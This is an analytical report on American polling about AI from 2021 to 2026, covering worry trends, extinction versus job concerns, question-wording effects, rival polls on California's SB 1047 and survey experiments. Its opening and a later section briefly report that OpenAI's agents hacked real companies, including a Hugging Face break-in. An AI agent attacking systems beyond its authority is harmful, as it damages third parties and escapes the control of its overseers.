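The same difficulty arose again in September 2026. Joseph Miller, the director of Pause AI UK, credited his group's surge to Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "Suddenly the message clicks", Miller said. But Coxon's warning came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had hacked real companies, which may have made the public readier to believe him than it had been to believe the signatories of 2023.

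## Surveys of how worried people are

Surveys are better evidence of how worried Americans in general are than letters or marches, because pollsters choose whom they ask. Far more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to destroy humanity. Worry rose sharply in 2023, but whether it has grown since then depends on the question asked.

### Pew's question since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, has the longest consistent series of surveys. Since November 2021 it has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the national results, and Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) splits them by party, counting independents with the party they lean toward. MarketingProfs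 gives the size of the 2025 sample.

| Survey dates | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Republicans more concerned | Democrats more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 45% | 31% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 45% | 31% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 59% | 46% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 55% | 46% |
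| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 49% | 56% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points and the share who felt mostly excited fell by five, so much of the new concern probably came from people who had been ambivalent. Pew's 2021 question was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people usually do, but Pew used the same wording in December 2022 and August 2023.

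After August 2023 the national figure stayed between 50% and 52%, which is effectively flat given the 2026 survey's margin of error of 1.8 points. Worry jumped when the public first encountered a fluent chatbot, then stopped rising even though AI systems became far more capable over those three years. Any claim that worry rises in step with capability would have to account for this pattern.

Overall concern changed little after 2023 partly because Democrats' concern rose by ten points while Republicans' fell by ten. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but barely changed among moderates in either party. All of the Democrats' rise and most of the Republicans' fall came after August 2024. That timing fits a reaction to President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025 and backed fast AI development, though Pew's figures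 cannot prove it. In April 2026, 64% of independent voters and 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavorably (Fox News, 2026).

Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly in the first two years, but among younger adults it kept rising. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among younger adults had reached 55% by June 2026, the first majority in that age group.

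Pew's question doesn't measure how strong people's concern is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and frightened by 2026 would give the same answer both times. Fox News's polls do measure strength, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. The increase was 13 points among voters under 30 and among liberals.

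On other repeated questions, concern fell. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and was still 31% in 2025. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also found that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried had fallen over three years, to around four in ten.

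The results are easier to reconcile if many people had no settled view of AI in 2023 and then took sides. In June 2025, Fox asked voters an open-ended question about their first reaction to AI. According to the Bengali news site Bong Shomoy, which translated Fox's report, 43% reacted negatively and 26% positively, both up eight points from 2023. If people took sides in this way, the share who are very worried would rise, but the share who say AI does more harm than good could fall, because people who had come to like AI would now say so.

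### Extinction compared with jobs, hacking and power bills

Polls in spring 2023 found very different levels of concern about catastrophic AI risk. In April, the polling company YouGov found that 46% of people were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In May, 61% of the 4,415 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. But when the research organization Rethink Priorities asked people that spring to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, about 42% chose nuclear war and about 4% chose AI, which came last. Rethink Priorities also estimated that about 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

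These answers don't contradict each other. Agreeing that a new technology poses risks to humanity takes little conviction, and being concerned about it takes somewhat more. Choosing AI over nuclear war means believing that AI is the greater danger. In 2023, most people accepted that AI could endanger everyone, but few thought an AI disaster was the most likely kind or expected one soon. Katja Grace had guessed something close to this in 2022.

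By autumn 2026 a larger minority seemed to take extinction seriously. The London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* adds the three groups together. Its headline treats these estimates of risk as fear, but a person who thinks the risk is moderate may not be worried about it.

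The 37% who chose the two strongest answers are a better guide. That share is close to the 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction from AI in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So about a third of Americans regard extinction as a serious prospect. Rethink Priorities' 2023 figure of 22%, which covered the next fifty years, suggests that the share was smaller then, but the three questions differ too much to measure the growth.

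YouGov asked the same question in 2023 and 2026. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their mind, their increased concern would raise the national figure by about five points.

The 19-point rise in liberals' worry about extinction is almost the same size as the 18-point rise in liberal Democrats' general concern about AI that Pew's surveys had recorded by June 2026. Some of the new worry about extinction is therefore probably a general dislike of AI, its makers and its political backers, which people express whenever a survey lets them say something negative about AI. Experts' warnings may have persuaded others, but the warnings themselves don't explain why they would persuade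 liberals and not conservatives.

More people worry about everyday AI harms than about extinction. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would widen economic inequality. Far fewer saw a high risk of extinction. When the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters whether economic disruption or loss of human control worried them more, they leaned toward economic disruption. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from its September survey that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others.

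The everyday harm that worries people most depends on which harms the pollster lists. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about several dangers one at a time. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77% worried AI would stir up political chaos, 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently, about two-thirds that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61% about the electricity it needs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. That poll also asked about data centers, which probably had people thinking about their power bills already.

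These lists rarely include children, although worry about them is widespread. In April 2025, Americans had mixed feelings about AI's effect on society but largely shared a concern for the youngest generation, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The list of worries differs from poll to poll, so nobody can say exactly how their order has changed. Jobs have stayed at or near the top, and worry about them has grown. In Pew surveys, the share who expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. It rose from 58% to 75% among Democrats but slipped from 70% to 68% among Republicans. Worry about the environment has also risen, at least among Democrats. About two-thirds of them were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about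 half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll cited by Common Dreams. Nothing in the surveys suggests that worry about extinction is about to overtake worry about jobs.

### Did worry rise after the hacking disclosures?

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 came closer to a warning shot than anything before it. Jacob Coxon's warning followed in September, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. If visible failures alarm the public, people should give more worried answers to the same survey question after July than before it.

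Pew's last survey ended on 28 June, about three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 adults a fixed set of AI questions in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both surveys provide a clean baseline, and repeating either set of questions would be the best test of whether the incidents changed how worried people are.

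The closest comparison across the summer comes from Reuters and Ipsos, which began asking in March 2026 whether AI was having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said it was in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. The August poll came after the hacking disclosure, so the rise more likely reflects the September warnings than the disclosure. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August sample was of similar size, chance alone could produce a three-point difference.

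Questions about the pace of AI let us compare a longer period, but only by mixing pollsters. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, 71% said so in an Economist/YouGov poll, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. In the autumn, after all the incidents, the Associated Press and the research institute NORC found 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

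These figures don't show a rise, especially once we account for the polls' different answer options. Pew let people answer that they were not sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone in that poll chose one of them. If we leave out the unsure people in Pew's survey, the share who thought AI was moving too quickly in February was 75%, already higher than AP-NORC's figure for the autumn. This doesn't mean that worry fell, since unsure people may well choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. But a large rise in alarm about the speed of AI should have shown up despite these differences.

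There are no earlier results to compare with the autumn's most quoted poll numbers. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The question did not specify the harm, which could range from layoffs to extinction. Distrust of the companies was also high before the incidents. In a poll of 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power.

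AP-NORC similarly found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. The same share said this about protecting the country's workforce, but only about half said it about technological innovation. The result shows that fear of losing control had become a common, bipartisan concern by October 2026. It does not show when that happened, and few people would probably call human control unimportant in any year.

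There is some evidence that worry really increased. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. But opinion was souring well before the summer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives and on education. Most likely, worry was already rising slowly and the incidents added little or increased it somewhat, but they certainly did not produce another 14-point jump.

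The hacking did no visible harm to ordinary people, which is a more likely explanation than lack of attention, since 69% of people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. ChatGPT reached millions of people directly in 2023, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked companies that most Americans had never heard of. The incidents may also have made worried people care more without making more people worried, which none of these questions would detect.

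### What a stated worry is worth

Many people have no firm opinion about AI. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought it was having a positive one, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. In the ABC News poll a few weeks later, also by Ipsos, almost everyone gave an answer, and 57% said AI was bad for society while 42% said it was good. The share calling AI bad was 18 points higher than in the first poll, and the share calling it good was 31 points higher. The wordings differ, but the simplest reading is that people with settled views are mostly hostile to AI and people who decide on the spot are less negative.

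People who don't vote may be the least settled in their views. When Public First asked whether the development of more advanced AI should pause, 22% of respondents nationally did not know, compared with 16% of those who had voted for Trump in 2024 and 13% of those who had voted for Harris. People who voted for neither must therefore have been unsure much more often. Politicians counting likely supporters have less reason to care about them.

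Presenting people with a list of dangers also suggests worries to them, or at least brings those worries to mind. Seven in ten people say they are concerned about permanent job losses when a pollster mentions them. In Fox's June 2025 poll, only 3% of voters gave the threat to jobs as their first reaction to AI, while 15% expressed fear and another 15% distrust. The comparison is a little unfair, because first reactions are usually feelings rather than forecasts. When the consulting firm Slingshot Strategies let people write at length in its *Focus Poll*, they often mentioned job losses, weak regulation and misinformation. Only a few brought up loss of control, saying that even the people building AI did not seem to feel in control of it.

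People also expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of Americans rate generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves. In the October ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good for them. People who expect the harm to fall mostly on others can be sincerely worried about AI and still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

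Hearing about AI is not the same as understanding it. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* (2025). In a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 72% had used an AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. The survey's online panel probably includes too many keen users of technology, but Pew and NORC found similar growth in use. People who know little about AI may still be right to worry. Their lack of knowledge mainly means that their answers can change quickly in response to a trusted politician or a frightening story.

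The strongest reason to doubt stated worry is that AI use has grown despite it. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that 64% of adults in Gallup's 2025 survey planned to avoid AI in their own lives for as long as possible. Yet the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and about one in four used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

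Regular users of AI are less worried about it than other people. Gallup asked whether AI is the latest in a long line of useful inventions or something new that threatens to harm people, and the public split 49% to 49%. But 71% of daily users of generative AI chose "useful", against 35% of people who never use it. If using AI caused that whole gap, turning one adult in six from a non-user into a daily user would lower the national share who see AI as a threat by about six points. Chatbot use grew by about one adult in six between Pew's two surveys, though most of the new users were probably not daily users, and Pew's measure of concern did not fall. Unless bad news about AI canceled out the effect of using it, much of the gap must exist because enthusiasts take up AI first.

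People can use AI and distrust it without contradiction. Employers increasingly expect workers to use it, and 38% of employed adults in Pew's survey use chatbots for work. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed for its October poll, regularly uses AI to write assignments and wants the government to protect children from it.

Resignation may do more than using AI does to make worried people less likely to demand political action. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then he brought up the film *Terminator*. He said of where AI was heading, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

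## Surveys of support for regulation, and how wording changes the answer

In polls, most Americans want the government to control AI. Since 2023, far more of them have favored slower development and stricter rules than have opposed them, whoever paid for the survey. The size of the majority varies much more. Between May and August 2024, support for one California bill ranged from 28% to 77%, and much of the difference came from how rival pollsters described the bill.

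### Slower, paused or stopped

Many of the most quoted figures come from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023. The institute wants AI development to slow and says it uses polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". For the institute's first poll, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 72% preferred slowing AI down. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that 56% in the same poll supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure.

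Other pollsters worded their questions about the pace of AI differently that year. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists most of the wordings below. The "too fast" question comes from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes.

| What respondents could choose in 2023 | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go "slowly and deliberately", or speed up | AI Policy Institute | 82% slowly, 8% speed up |
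| Slow AI down, or develop it more quickly | AI Policy Institute | 72% slow down, 12% more quickly |
| Whether stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good | AI Policy Institute | 62% agree, 26% disagree |
| A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | YouGov | 58% support, 23% oppose |
| A pause on some AI research, with a view from each side | Rethink Priorities | 51% support, 25% oppose |
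| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | AI Policy Institute | 49% support, 25% oppose |
| AI development is too fast, fine or too slow | Sentience Institute | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow |
| Slow AI down, continue at about the same pace, or accelerate | Public First | 33% slow, 39% same pace, 11% accelerate |

In the AI Policy Institute's own questions, support ranged from 49% for a legally enforced pause to 82% for going "slowly and deliberately". Few people will argue against being deliberate, but an enforced pause is a concrete policy that would leave some people worse off. The institute's press release compared the 72% who wanted to slow down with 8% who wanted to speed up. AI Impacts' list instead pairs the 72% with 12%, and gives the 8% for the "slowly and deliberately" question.

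Offering a middle option changes the answer even more. When Public First let people choose the current pace, only a third wanted to slow down. Some of the 72% were probably content with the pace of AI in 2023 but picked slower because they had to choose between slower and faster. The finding that few people want AI to go faster is more robust, because their share never rose above 12% in any of these surveys.

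Rethink Priorities tried to write a more neutral version of YouGov's question about the pause letter. YouGov had told respondents in one version that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed, while Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" had and that others disagreed. Its April 2023 survey of 2,444 adults found support seven to ten points lower than in YouGov's versions. The counterargument alone doesn't explain the difference, because one of YouGov's versions also mentioned the opposing case and 60% still supported the pause. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and recruited its sample differently.

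Rethink Priorities warned that some survey answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because a pollster has asked. Its own survey found that 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 21% against. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question three months earlier and found 55% in favor and 41% against. GPT-4 and the pause letter came out between the two polls, which may explain part of the change, but support would not usually rise 15 points in three months if people had settled views.

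Support was also lower when a pollster described an actual law. In the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, 48% of 1,222 adults surveyed in December 2023 backed the European Union's AI Act after reading about its tiers of rules.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 gave its supporters and opponents a reason to pay for polls. It would have required companies that spend more than $100 million training an AI model to write safety plans to prevent mass casualties or damage. According to The American Prospect, the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of the industry's best practice if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

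| Date in 2024 | Sponsor | Californians surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill | | 77% support |
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | 1,005 | 28% support, 46% oppose |
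| Late August | AI Policy Institute | | 70% support |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute, with a critic of the bill | 1,018 | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The Chamber of Commerce hired Adam Rosenblatt of the firm Bold Decision, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full questionnaire. Rosenblatt told respondents that the bill would create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI models, and that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". He added that some people thought such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. He did not mention safety or give any argument for the bill. In the question just before, he had told respondents that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs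 within five years.

A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question's language came from the bill. The bill did contain penalties, and early versions created a new state office, but these provisions would have applied to a startup only if it spent more than $100 million on a single model. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, called the question a push poll, meaning a poll designed to spread a message. He had an interest in discrediting it, but a Democratic strategist with no role in the bill made much the same criticism to the magazine.

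According to *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the AI Policy Institute told respondents in July that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It then gave arguments from both sides, including opponents' fears for innovation, small developers and open-source software. This wording was much fairer than the Chamber's, but it left out the new state office, the least popular part of the bill. When the institute asked about the parts separately, 73% backed an emergency shutdown capability and 53% backed the office. Among Republicans, only 36% backed the office.

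Support in the July poll fell when the questions moved from the bill itself to official action on it. While 59% of respondents supported SB 1047, 52% wanted Newsom to sign it and 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it. Opposition did not grow, but more respondents were unsure. When the institute asked respondents how a legislator's support for the bill would affect their vote, 47% said it would make no difference.

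The September poll is the best evidence on the bill. Colson wrote it with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. They described the safety requirements, the new state board and the attorney general's powers, and gave each side's main argument. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% were in favor, including 53% of Republicans. That is close to the institute's earlier results and more than double the Chamber's. The Chamber's low figure therefore mostly reflects how the Chamber described the bill. It also shows how easily an unanswered hostile campaign might win over people who had never heard of SB 1047.

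Colson and Ball also tried harder tests. When they set out the arguments at greater length, 54% sided with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. Democratic support fell most, from 68% on the opening question to 61% after the longer arguments and 50% after the names. Republican support went from 53% to 46% to 47%. The named critics included two Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and the named supporters included Elon Musk. This looks like voters taking cues from their party's leaders, but the reasons in the question changed along with the names, so the effect of the names alone is uncertain.

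### When the question states a cost

Opponents of regulation can fairly object that many polls ask people whether they want safety without mentioning what they would give up. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, did mention the tradeoff. It found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data security rules for AI, even if that meant slower progress, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Support differed little between Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%). SCSP had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for slowing down, so the result is more convincing than the same figure would be from a campaign group.

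The wording still favored the cautious answer. Respondents had to choose between "maintaining" rules and "reducing" them, which made rules the status quo. The question also mentioned data security, which is popular with people who never think about advanced AI. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked a more balanced question in March 2025. In *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules and more competitiveness, even at greater risk. The 62% figure is 18 points below Gallup's result, about the difference one would expect when the alternative sounds reasonable.

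Politicians' most common objection to strict AI rules is that the United States would lose its lead to China. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, have all made this argument. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, about eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would accept stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, and a majority said they would. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that Republicans were more divided than Democrats, though more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

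In Gallup's survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but voters may doubt that safety rules would make the country lose the race. TIME reported that a large majority rejected an unregulated race in a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* reports lower support for a more specific plan, with half of voters in favor of using America's lead to impose strict safety measures and testing.

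None of these questions tested whether people would still support regulation if it slowed cures for disease, which may be the drawback they would mind most. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, 83% of adults called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. A majority of the same respondents did not want such AI built under current conditions, but the poll did not make them choose between regulation and faster cures.

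The costs in these polls are also vague and fall on the whole country. Rosenblatt's question about SB 1047 named jobs and companies leaving the respondent's own state, and most respondents did not support the bill. His wording also hid the bill's purpose, so the result can't show how much the threat to jobs alone reduced support. A fair test would describe SB 1047 accurately to everyone and mention the local job losses to a random half.

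### Majorities that depend on the alternative

Several of the large majorities reported in 2026 come from questions that offered no alternative to choose. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for AI rules, cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. The Rainey Center, a Washington policy group, asked whether 2028 presidential candidates should have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, and 81% called this essential or important, according to *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath). Someone who cares only about jobs would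 give the same answer as someone who wants laboratories to test their models, and few people think candidates should have no plan. The AP-NORC finding that eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control has the same weakness, because it measures approval of a goal but not of the means.

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before the institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although the two policies are hard to reconcile. Respondents rated each approach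 separately, so they could approve of every cautious-sounding one.

The institute's other 64% figure is firmer, because people had to pick one position on superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides it into 30% who never wanted superhuman AI developed and 34% who wanted it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's publisher takes donations from the institute.

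However, the poll introduced people to the subject before asking these questions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which mentioned "enormous benefits", "extreme risks" and the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents then rated a list of reasons for and against development, including human extinction. The briefing was fairly balanced, but it made people think about a subject that most had hardly considered. The results are therefore a fair guide to what Americans might say after a short introduction, but a less reliable guide to the views they already held.

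Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and 72% of those with high scores were unwilling to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This counts against the idea that opposition comes mainly from ignorance. But people who called themselves advanced or expert users of AI were more open to unrestricted development, so the relationship depends on whether knowledge is tested or self-reported.

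In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute gave voters a real choice between bans and rules. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on 10–11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes three pairings:

| Options | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
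| Mandatory safety standards, or the temporary ban | 66% standards, 21% ban |

One survey asked about a ban that would last until research proved more powerful AI systems safe. Nearly two-thirds of respondents preferred it to no regulation, but only 21% chose it when they could choose standards instead. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which amounts to a temporary ban on smarter-than-human systems only. Campaigners who quote the 82% as support for a ban and critics who quote the 21% as proof that hardly anyone wants one are both relying on the format of a question.

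The same thing happened with data centers. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI rules, 57% wanted to ban data centers from their area, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections such as worker retraining. The 19-point difference is a good estimate of how much the alternative alone can change responses, since the sponsor, the sample and the wording of the ban stayed the same.

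The institute's 78% for standards over no regulation is its weakest evidence, because hardly any politician proposes to leave all responsibility with people who use AI illegally. Support is lower for options under debate in Washington. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, although those under 35 were split, with 50% for required review. National-security testing by the federal government had 59% support. These overall majorities are still clear, and they are more useful evidence than the larger ones. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that 81% chose guardrails over no regulation in both of its surveys earlier in the year, which covered eight states and ten close House districts.

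### Experiments on extinction stories

Comparing polls can't isolate the effect of wording, because the polls also differ in date and sample. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read different texts.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test a complaint made in the dispute over the pause letter, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, they showed some participants news headlines about catastrophic risk and others headlines about AI's immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

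This is good evidence against the idea that one fear crowds out the other in a reader's mind. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the evidence doesn't settle whether extinction talk changes what governments fund, which experts they consult or what regulators look at. Voters may be able to worry about both, but a legislature has limited time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that critics would also have to show that extinction talk caused the shift. The hype and investment they blame on it, for example, may have followed from ChatGPT instead.

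The experiments are also a limited guide to policy support. Reading a headline in a survey is artificial, its effect may fade within days, and greater worry about catastrophe does not necessarily lead people to favor a particular law. The loaded descriptions of SB 1047 would be better tested in an experiment than in two rival press releases, because respondents who had not heard of the bill based their views almost entirely on the description they read.

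### Plain questions and party differences

Researchers who aren't campaigning on the issue have asked simpler questions. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The question included no arguments and mentioned no dangers. Of those surveyed, 68% answered too little, 22% about right and 8% too much. The share answering too little had been 65% in the spring, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the respondents took part in both surveys.

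In early June, a poll of 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a news service, found that only 45% thought there was too little regulation, while 23% thought it was about right and 13% thought there was too much. Roughly a fifth gave no opinion, compared with 1% in the Annenberg survey. Excluding them raises the share for too little to about 56%, so different treatment of the undecided explains about half of the gap between the two polls. In both, people who want more regulation outnumber those who want less by at least three to one, and this result doesn't depend on how a bill is described.

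The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has respondents read arguments for and against a proposal before they decide. It surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that people are wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary" of unconstrained AI. If people supported rules only because a word in the question frightened them, reading the arguments against those rules should have reduced support more.

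Majorities in both parties support regulation, but the gap between the parties depends on what the question is about. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on most safety measures. In a Vanderbilt University poll of March 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The gap was 22 points on Annenberg's question, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answered that the government had done too little.

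The most likely reason is that Annenberg's respondents were judging the government's record under a Republican president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. A Republican who approves of Trump can want AI regulated and still hesitate to say that the government has failed to regulate it. Polls about principles can therefore overstate how easily the two parties would agree on a law while one of them holds the White House.

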